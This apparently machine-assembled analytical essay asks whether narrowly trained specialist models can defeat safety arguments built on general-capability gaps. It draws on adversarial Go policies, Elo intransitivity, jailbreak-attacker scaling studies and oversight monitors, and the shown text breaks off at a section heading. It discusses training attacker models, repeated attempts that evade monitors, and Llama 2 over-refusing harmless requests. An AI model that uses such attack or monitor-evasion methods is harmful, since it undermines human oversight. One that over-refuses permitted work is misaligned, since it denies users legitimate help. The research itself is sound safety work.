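# Narrowly trained AI systems and safety margins based on general capability

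## What a capability margin is and how a specialist could beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a Go program that loses to amateurs but wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo plays at a superhuman level (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go system.

Many AI safety arguments rest on the assumption that results like this do not occur, or occur only in board games. These arguments start from a system's *general capability*, which is its ability across many tasks, summarised as one number. The difference in general capability between two opposing systems, such as an attacker and its target, is the *capability gap*. The gap becomes a *capability margin* when someone uses it to argue that the weaker system cannot do some harm, or that the stronger one can resist it. The obvious threat to such a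 margin is a *specialist*, a system trained for one narrow task, whatever its ability elsewhere. A specialist's general score may be a poor guide to how well it does that task.

### Putting general capability into one number

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in turn. Researchers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and then look for a way to add the scores up. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such total, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares it to an IQ test. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's number to its expected score on each of them:

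$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope, so a model at 140 should score 25% on it and a model at 150 should score 72%.

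A single number mostly works well for broad models, though it isn't obvious that it should. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks. One underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks tracked it closely. The paper also treats this as a weakness of current testing, because tests whose scores rise and fall together may be measuring much the same thing.

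Some researchers use a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Others use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These are *Elo ratings*, which are also used in chess. Each player has a single score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one beats the other. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

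### Training a specialist, and counting its successes

Developers usually make a specialist out of an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as training a model further on additional data to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use as a form of fine-tuning, improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Neither technique requires the resulting model to be good at anything beyond the task it was trained for.

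A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a language model's safeguards and draw out harmful content. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and puts indirect prompt injection, the planted kind, in a separate class. Red-teaming is the organised search for weaknesses that such attacks exploit, usually before release and with the developer's approval.

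The usual measure of an attacker is its *attack success rate*. This can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, and the two can differ enormously. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because researchers in one published comparison gave their own method that many tries per request but scored a rival method on a single output. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, and those figures alone don't show which method is better.

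Mistakes in judging success also distort the measured rate. In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, but their measured rates are 60% and 46% because the automatic judge, though 80% accurate on both, makes different kinds of error on each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also treats the choice of how many attempts to count as separate from the accuracy of the judge.

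### The margin argument

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows.

1. Skill at the dangerous task rises with general capability.
2. This system is well below the general capability that the task needs, or well below that of its opponent.
3. So it will fail at the task.

People use capability margins in at least four areas. Red-teaming researchers use them in forecasts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) fitted attack success to the capability gap across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, and predicted that human testers will lose their effectiveness once models surpass them. Researchers in scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, often reason from the same gap. AI companies use a capability margin as a safety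 buffer when they treat a model that tests well short of a danger threshold as safe until the next round of tests. Legislators rely on one when they attach duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which they use as a proxy for general capability.

The conclusion is sometimes reassuring, but it is worrying for oversight, where people want the weaker party to win. A specialist that beat the stronger party would be welcome there. Specialists include small models trained only to catch a larger model's misbehaviour, as well as small models trained only to attack.

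Specialisation challenges the claim that skill at a task rises with general capability. A low general score can be accurate even though the specialist does the task well. The claim could mean only that more capable models are better at the task on average, or it could mean that general capability sets a ceiling, so that no system below a certain level can do the task well, however anyone trains it. A correlation across many models supports the weaker reading, but a safety argument needs something close to the stronger one, because an attacker can pick or build an exception.

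Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) make the claim precise in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In their model, skill at an oversight game is flat up to some minimum level of general capability, then rises linearly, and then levels off when additional intelligence no longer helps. The curve assigns one skill value to each general rating and has no term for training on the game itself. This fits their experiments, in which they prompted existing models to play each role and trained none of them. They list this as a limitation and explain that many of the models were proprietary and could not be fine-tuned. Panfilov and colleagues did fine-tune their attackers, but only to stop them refusing to take part. They also acknowledge that their framework might miss the jump in attacking skill if someone trained a weak model into a much stronger attacker.

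Both studies therefore describe how skill varies among models that nobody trained for the task, not how training would change that skill. Similarly, schoolchildren's marks in history predict their marks in chemistry fairly well, but we can't use that correlation to estimate how much a year of chemistry lessons helps a child who is bad at history.

General indices can also underrate or omit specialists. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. It leaves out any model without at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and a program that can do only one thing would rarely qualify. The benchmarks in the pool may not cover the dangerous task either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general pool contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for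 that skill. A general score therefore estimates cybersecurity skill largely from performance on other tasks.

None of this shows that the strong reading is false outside Go. Narrow training has to build on existing abilities, and a model that cannot hold a conversation is unlikely to become a skilled manipulator however long anyone trains it. The Go program also had an unusually convenient opponent, which never changed and whose network it could query freely during training. Panfilov and colleagues defend their curves with a similar point, that language models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones. A specialist threatens a margin much less if it works only against one fixed opponent than if it also works against new ones.

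### Three comparisons

How much a specialist exceeds expectations depends on what it is compared with, and one comparison is easily mistaken for another. In an invented example, a small model succeeds in 10% of test cases before narrow training and 50% afterwards. Generalists with the same general capability average 30%, and the best generalist available, with the same number of attempts and the same access to the target, succeeds in 80%. Training has then added 40 percentage points, and the specialist is 20 points above the prediction from its general capability but 30 points below the best generalist.

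**Against its own untrained base.** The 40-point gain shows that the training worked, but not that the margin argument failed, because the base may have been scoring below its ability. The clearest example is refusal. A model with ordinary safeguards will often refuse to attack another model, and so score close to zero. Fine-tuning that only removes the refusals could raise its score to the 30% that its general capability predicted. That would be a large gain over the base, but it would be consistent with the margin argument. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from all their attackers so that refusing would not be mistaken for a lack of ability.

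**Comparing a specialist's result on its task with the prediction from its general capability** is the only one of these comparisons that measures *specialisation gain*, the amount by which the result exceeds the prediction. To compute it, one fits a curve of task results against general scores across many generalists, then subtracts the curve's value at the specialist's general score from the specialist's result. Epoch AI does something close to this for ordinary models when it compares a domain score with a general one. In its example, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

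A model can therefore be uneven by a few points without any narrow training, so a gain from specialisation means little unless it is clearly larger than that. The size of a gain in percentage points also depends partly on the test. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a shallower slope. A specialist with a general index score of 140 that performed like a model scoring 150 would gain 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML.

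The general score can be measured before or after the narrow training. Narrow training can damage a model's other abilities, which lowers its general score and therefore the prediction. If the later score is used, a specialist could show a specialisation gain without having improved at its task. Where a base model exists, its score before the narrow training is the better choice, since a safety argument would usually have had to rely on that score.

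**Against the best generalist with the same access and budget.** A specialist that beats a low prediction may still be well behind the strongest general-purpose model, and an attacker with access to both would use the stronger one. This comparison shows whether specialists matter once strong generalists are available. It is only fair if both sides get the same number of attempts, the same view of the target and similar spending on training and computing. Wang and colleagues tracked the resources their Go program used to rule out what they call the degenerate attack of simply training KataGo for longer. Repeated attempts can also be mistaken for skill. Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate against an older model with a reputation for safety by sampling 50 responses to each request, without a jailbreak, though many of the requests were harmless.

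A specialist can matter even when the best generalist outperforms it. The strongest models often run behind a company's safeguards, where they may refuse to help with an attack and the company can cut off a user who keeps asking, whereas an attacker can run a small model with downloadable weights on their own machine. Cost can also make specialists useful for defence. A *monitor* is a model or classifier that reads another system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags harmful ones. It may have to check every message, and a small specialist may be the only kind its operator can afford to run that often.

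## When a single rating can and cannot rank opponents

A capability margin treats strength as one number. The side with the higher number should win more often, and increasingly so as the difference grows. Elo ratings rest on the same assumption about the players of a game, where it is easy to check by comparing the results with the formula.

### What the Elo formula assumes

Write $r_i$ for the rating of player $i$. The predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

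$$p_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-x/400}}$$

For example, a 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning. Conversely, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}(p/(1-p))$ points.

A game is *non-transitive* when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Elo ratings can't represent this because the favourite always has the higher rating. If A is favoured over B and B over C, then A's rating must be higher than C's, which makes A the favourite against C too. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating. Elo would therefore predict even odds for every game between them.

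The formula also requires leads to add up, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. These results contain no cycle, but no set of ratings fits them, because under the formula the first two imply that A beats C only 69% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if, for every three players, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are typically transitive but don't meet this condition.

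Elo still often predicts well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo strongly predicts the results of real games even though the game records violate the formula's assumptions. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), a tournament of about a thousand games between negotiating AI agents, the ratings correctly predicted the winner 90% of the time, though these were the same games used to calculate the ratings. Each agent had separate ratings for making and receiving requests, just as Engels and colleagues rated each language model separately as overseer and as adversary.

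Splitting the ratings further can change the order. *SocialGym* (2026) rates ten language models on 18 competitive games, then refits the ratings for each type of game. On normal-form games, in which players choose at the same time, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 points behind. Under the rating formula, the smaller model should win about 72% of their games. The overall ranking doesn't show this because it closely follows the ranking on a different group of games, in which players have secret roles.

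### Adding a cyclic term

Balduzzi and colleagues extend the formula so that it can represent cycles. Each player keeps a rating and also gets a short list of numbers, $c_i$, which describes something like its style:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\left(r_i-r_j+c_i^{\top}\Omega c_j\right)$$

In the simplest version, each player has two such numbers, $c_i=(a_i,b_i)$, and the matrix $\Omega$ makes the extra term equal $a_ib_j-b_ia_j$. Because the matrix is antisymmetric, swapping the two players flips the sign of the term, so their chances of winning still sum to one. If we draw each player's pair as an arrow from a common centre, the term raises $i$'s chance of winning whenever $j$'s arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$'s. Three arrows of equal length, spaced a third of a turn apart, give rock-paper-scissors.

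This was tried on results from eight Go programs, three of which form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that uses only its value network (which estimates who is winning), another that uses only its policy network (which proposes moves), and Zen, a separate program.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | With cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
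| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the favourite wrong in two of the three pairings, and the extended formula gets all three right. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the extended formula has three adjustable numbers per player instead of one. The formula also estimates a player's style only from that player's games, so it can describe a cycle that has already appeared in the results but can't predict how a specialist that nobody has built yet would perform.

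### The Go adversary in Elo points

The adversary, Wang and colleagues' name for the Go program trained to beat KataGo, forms a much more lopsided cycle with KataGo and an amateur. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is a lead of 623 points. That result was measured, but the other two needed to work out the cycle are assumptions chosen for illustration: KataGo leads the amateur by 1,500 points, and the amateur beats the adversary 90% of the time, a lead of 382 points.

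A single rating based on the first two results puts the adversary 623 + 1,500 = 2,123 points above the amateur. With that gap, the amateur should win about five games in a million, rather than nine in ten.

A fairer summary rates each player by its average lead over all three players, counting zero against itself. The adversary's rating is (623 − 382)/3, or about +80. KataGo's is +292 and the amateur's is −373. The cyclic part is what remains of each lead after subtracting the difference between the two players' ratings.

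| Pairing | Lead from results | Lead from ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary over KataGo | +623 | −212 | +835 |
| KataGo over amateur | +1,500 | +665 | +835 |
| Amateur over adversary | +382 | −453 | +835 |

The remainder is the same in every pairing and larger than any lead the ratings predict. On ratings alone, KataGo should beat the adversary 77% of the time. The cycle here is real because each player beats the next. The remainder alone wouldn't prove that, since the 60%, 60% and 95% example above also leaves one, of about 124 points.

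The assumed figures affect the size of the remainder, but the cycle exists as long as an amateur usually loses to KataGo and usually beats the adversary. There is decent evidence for both. A Go novice on Wang's team beat the adversary, and on a public Go server the adversary played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. KataGo's lead over the amateur is probably well above 1,500, because Wang and colleagues estimate that even with much less search it is more than 600 points above the world's top-ranked player. A lead of 3,000 would raise the remainder to 1,335. Wang and colleagues reached the 600-point estimate by adding up leads between Go programs, and they say that this critically assumes transitivity at high levels of play. Adding leads may be reasonable among programs that all try to play good Go, but adding them through the adversary gave the amateur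 only a five-in-a-million chance of beating it.

A specialist's average rating also depends on who else is in the pool. With ten copies of KataGo, one amateur and the adversary, the adversary comes first at +487, ahead of KataGo at +73. With ten amateurs and one KataGo, it comes last at −266, below the amateurs at −93, although its play is identical in both pools. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) also argues that different rating systems can give vastly different answers from the same results when those results contain cycles. A low rating earned in a broad pool is therefore a poor guide to how a specialist will do against the one opponent it was built to beat.

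### Beating one opponent and playing well

Game theory has a name for the ideal specialist. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent, however badly it does against others. The opponent's *exploitability* is the amount it loses to its best response, compared with what a perfect player would be sure of getting. For a strategy $\pi$ in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

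$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-v(\pi,b(\pi))$$

where $v^*$ is the payoff under perfect play, $b(\pi)$ is the best response and $v(\pi,b(\pi))$ is what $\pi$ gets against it. Someone who always plays rock is as exploitable as a player can be. The best response is to play paper every time, which takes no skill and loses every game to scissors. The perfect strategy, choosing at random, only breaks even against the same opponent.

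An opponent that doesn't change is effectively part of the environment, so a program can learn what works against it through repeated play, using ordinary reinforcement learning. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to estimate best responses in games too large to solve. In a miniature form of poker, the paper compares an exploiter trained this way with a nearly perfect player, both facing the same weak opponent. The exploiter won 93% of what a best response could have won, while the nearly perfect player won only 30%, because perfect play is designed to protect a player against every opponent rather than to take advantage of a particular one.

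The exploiter can also be very small. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, at about the level of elite human players. They then froze Solly and trained a network with three layers of 64 units to beat it, which won 56% of 1,000 hands. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model not trained against Solly, won 45%. The exploiter's margin was much smaller than in Go, and a network with layers four times as large did no better, so Solly may not have had much left to exploit.

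An agent with a high rating can still be easy to exploit. *VGC-Bench* (2025) took the top-rated agent from each of four versions of a competitive Pokémon game and trained an exploiter against it. After three million training steps, every exploiter was winning almost all its games, though the exploiters had started as copies of an agent that had already learned to play by imitation. One of the top-rated agents had beaten an intermediate human player five times out of five. *FootsiesGym* (2026) found that, in a simple fighting game, the agent with a winning record against all the others wasn't significantly harder to exploit than several of those it beat. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), the second- and third-placed programs in a 2016 poker competition would lose more to a worst-case opponent than if they folded every hand.

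### The spinning-top argument

This might matter less against very strong systems. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that cycles shrink as skill rises. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. Games that people enjoy must reward practice, so that better players mostly beat worse ones, but must also allow different styles that counter one another. Style decides many games between middling players, but the best players can cope with almost any style, so the shape narrows towards the top. It also narrows towards the bottom, because few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything.

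"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies of intermediate skill, each beating the next. In the proof, two players spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board as a code for who they are, with room for about 1,000 bits each. Each then looks up which of them is supposed to win and plays accordingly. Because these strategies sometimes lose on purpose, the theorem doesn't establish anything about cycles among players who are trying to win. The claim that there is little cycling among the strongest players rests on experiments.

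For eight board games, Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 players each, mostly by varying how far ahead a standard search program looked. They sorted the players into clusters. The top cluster holds the players in a mixture that no player in the pool can beat on average. Removing those players and repeating the procedure gives each next cluster. A large cluster indicates a lot of cycling, and the largest ones appeared at medium strength, as predicted. But the boards were tiny (Go was 3×3 and 4×4), and no player was trained against a particular opponent. The ninth data set came from AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, whose training did include agents built to exploit the others. Czarnecki and colleagues observe that cycles started to emerge in those data as the exploiters joined.

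Human games show the same pattern. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed over a billion online games and found more cycling between ratings of 1300 and 1700 than above or below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Despite the large number of games, two choices in the chess analysis weaken its support for this pattern. Sanjaya and colleagues treated each band of ratings as one player, so averaging would hide an individual who was unusually good against one opponent. When two bands had no games against each other, they filled the gap with the result predicted by Elo, which always produces transitive predictions.

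The Go adversary is a direct test of whether cycles die out at KataGo's level, and Wang and colleagues present it as one. If cycles died out there, a beginner-level player could not beat KataGo, but the adversary does. The clustering procedure would put all three players from the worked example in the top cluster, including both KataGo and the beginner-level adversary.

A weaker form of the argument could still hold. KataGo is superhuman but not perfect, and cycles may well vanish near perfect play, since a perfect player would have no weaknesses for an adversary to find. There is also some evidence that cycles shrink as play improves. When Dewey and colleagues trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly in a three-player game, the exploiters' average winnings fell from about 1 unit per round against a barely trained version to about 0.25 against later ones. These figures are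 lower bounds, since a better exploiter might win more. But the weaker form isn't much use for a safety margin, because beating every human doesn't show how close a system is to perfect play.

### What a specialist needs

A best response is specific to the opponent it was trained against. After KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a newer network that was searching only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against updated networks, and it won 47% of its games against the newer network even when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports new adversaries that won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 and 56% against a stronger one from May 2024. An update therefore removes a specialist's advantage until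 someone can train against the new version. A language model with downloadable weights stays the same for anyone who keeps a copy, but a company can change a hosted model without notice.

Training also needs many cheap attempts. A million steps against Solly cost very little because both players were small programs running on the researchers' own machines. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised chips for a day in large games, and their exploiter could also consult the opponent's policy while planning its moves. An attacker who pays for each query, or loses the account after a few suspicious ones, finds training much harder.

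The learner must also be able to tell when it is getting closer to success. In chess, the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained beat an opponent trained on 50,000 batches of data but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. They think it failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. This failure of training doesn't show that those versions had no weaknesses. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by first training their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo.

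How often the specialist has to succeed also matters. If one win in 100 independent games is enough, a player 800 points behind has a 63% chance, the same as it would have in a single game with a rating nearly 900 points higher. Repeated attempts help a specialist whose trick works only occasionally, though this advantage doesn't come from specialisation. Repetition works against a monitor, because one missed attack may be enough to defeat it.

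A player who relies on one trick loses the advantage when opponents are sufficiently varied. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a strategy that beats every member of a cluster must itself belong to a higher cluster, so a player who has to beat such a varied group must be better overall. Someone attacking a single deployed model doesn't have to beat a varied group, but a system that must persuade many different people comes closer to having to do so.

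## How well general capability predicts attack and oversight results

A table of game results can be used to check whether one rating per player explains the results. Language models mostly take tests rather than play each other, so researchers have usually started by measuring how much of the variation in benchmark scores one number per model can explain. Two larger studies then use such a number to predict what happens when one model attacks or oversees another.

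### What one factor leaves unexplained

The usual tool is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of columns that captures the most variation between models, and the second is the sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. The first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

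A single factor usually explains more of the variance in language models' scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose results Krakauer summarises, found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a share of 75% for 156 models. Krakauer found 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

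Even with these shares of the variance explained, individual models' scores can differ noticeably from the prediction. If one factor explains 75% of the variance, predictions from it typically miss by half a standard deviation of the scores, because the typical miss is the square root of the unexplained share (0.25). If it explains 90%, the typical miss is about a third of a standard deviation. A gain from specialisation is hard to distinguish from this ordinary variation unless it is larger.

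Some of the shared variation reflects progress over time. Recent models do better than early ones on almost every task, so a sample covering several years will show strong correlations whatever the reason for the improvement. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, but its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that long time ranges and sparse data push such figures up.

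Krakauer tries to avoid this problem by analysing each period separately, on four benchmarks. The first component explains 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80%, and then 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The last figure comes from only four models, and with that few models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance by chance. It is therefore weak evidence that the general factor is breaking up. Krakauer also says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

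Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks for that second factor in a larger and more varied set of tests, including computer use, video and games. The first component explained about half of the variance, and the second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three found in a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

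Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for capability margins because, in the contingent world, the correlation depends on what developers chose to train, and anyone who chooses differently can break it. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

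### A test that general capability barely predicts

Epoch AI suggests that one way to distinguish the two possibilities is to find an unusual test that models haven't trained on and check whether its scores follow the general component. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test close to this for a skill that matters to oversight. The model must say which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

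Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to motivating questions about safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher reported strong confidence in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferences in these pairs 77% of the time.

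The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the rest scored between about 41% and the high fifties. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks. Almost all of the 19 scored within two standard deviations of chance, and a general capability index would not have predicted any of these results.

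With 92 pairs, though, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead could be luck. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it rose by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time, which suggests that the lead isn't entirely luck.

Some of the failure also seems to come from the models' habit of dwelling on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, rather than from a lack of judgement. They did this even though they saw the same instructions against it as the researchers. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18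 pairs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, because researchers spent perhaps ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search.

Nobody has fine-tuned a model for TASTE, so it doesn't show how much specialisation would improve results. The closest experiment showed models examples of researchers' preferences, which helped some models and not others. Many models learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. TASTE is therefore evidence that a high general score doesn't guarantee good judgement of research, but it is weaker evidence that a small trained judge could do better.

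### Attack success against the capability gap

Attack success follows general capability much more closely. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 models with downloadable weights to remove their refusals, then used them to attack 29 targets, including commercial reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used four published methods in which one language model writes prompts for another. In three of these, the attacker adapts its prompts to the target's replies. They tested each attacker-target pair on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, they used the results from the most successful method.

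Unlocking changed an attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, the measure of general capability, by at most four percentage points, so the attackers kept roughly the general capability they started with. But it lowered the scores of two of the Qwen models by 18 points on a test of following instructions.

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation of at least 0.84). Success fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

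To turn this into a prediction, Panfilov and colleagues use the logit, which converts a proportion into the logarithm of its odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the attacker scores $a$ on MMLU-Pro and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)$$

and the predicted attack success rate (ASR) satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=k\,\delta+b$$

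The slope $k$ sets how quickly the attacker's success rate falls as the target's score rises relative to the attacker's, and $b$ sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target with the same score. On the logit scale, a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for nearly five times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30, though both are ten points. Panfilov and colleagues chose this scale because improvements near the top of an exam are harder to get. Their data don't show whether it works better than a simple ratio of the two scores, which fitted about equally well. Few of the models scored near the top, where the choice makes the most difference.

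The curve fits most targets well, but it fits less well for the two targets that were stronger than every attacker, which matter most to a safety margin. Averaged over all targets, the capability gap explains 64% of the variation in success on the logit scale. On the scale of ordinary success rates, it explains around 80% for several of the Qwen models but only 29% for o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two stronger targets. Their lower figures may partly reflect a narrower range of results, but they also mean that the attacker's general score predicts success less well against them.

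The trend also held on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic harms. Every attacker did better than on the original requests, but success still rose with general capability at about the same rate. Better attack methods, however, raised success and let attackers succeed across wider capability gaps, although the attackers' MMLU-Pro scores stayed the same. So a weak model's result depends on something other than its general capability, even without any further training.

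Panfilov and colleagues also asked which parts of MMLU-Pro best predicted attacking skill. Every part predicted it fairly well, since stronger models do better at nearly everything, but social-science parts such as psychology were better predictors than the scientific and technical ones. They speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. They acknowledge that a multiple-choice psychology exam doesn't measure persuasion directly, and the correlation can't establish causation. If they are right, though, someone developing an attacker could focus training on a fairly specific skill.

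The early Llama models are the clearest exception to the curve. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller of the first Llama 3 models resisted attack far better than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Based on the curve fitted to each target, an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed less than 2% of the time against the smallest Llama 2, about 14% against the Llama 3 model, and 77% against a typical target outside this group.

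Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the difference came from safety training. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, including some harmless requests, while Llama 3 seems to have been trained against attacks like the ones in the study. If so, these models are, in a limited sense, specialists in defense. Narrow training made them more resistant to attack than their general capability predicted, and it made Llama 2 less useful. Later Llama releases returned to the trend, so the extra resistance came from training choices rather than the model family.

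### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to predict how often human red-teamers will succeed against future models. They treat a human as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and use a median curve that leaves out the four Llama models, with $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. On that curve, a human would succeed 49% of the time against a target scoring 0.85, 11% against one scoring 0.95, and 0.7% against one scoring 0.99.

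However, the published numbers don't agree well with each other. Panfilov and colleagues also list a slope and an intercept for each target. Leaving out the same four Llama models, the median slope in that list is 1.45 and the median intercept is +1.23, whereas the stated curve has an intercept of −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, the stated curve gives a 31% success rate and the listed medians give 77%. The second figure agrees better with the paper's own description of its results, that an attacker is highly effective as long as it matches its target's capability. With the listed medians, a human would still succeed 53% of the time against a target at 0.95 and 9% at 0.99, so success would still fall as models improve, but much later.

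A more basic problem with giving human red-teamers an MMLU-Pro score is that the exam tests academic knowledge, while red-teaming is a specialist skill. Two people with the same score would get the same forecast, even if one had years of practice at finding jailbreaks and the other had none. Panfilov and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that humans keep learning and carry an exploit from one harmful request to the next, which their four methods don't capture. The forecast assumes that this kind of practice won't make up for a growing capability gap.

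### A specialisation gain in numbers

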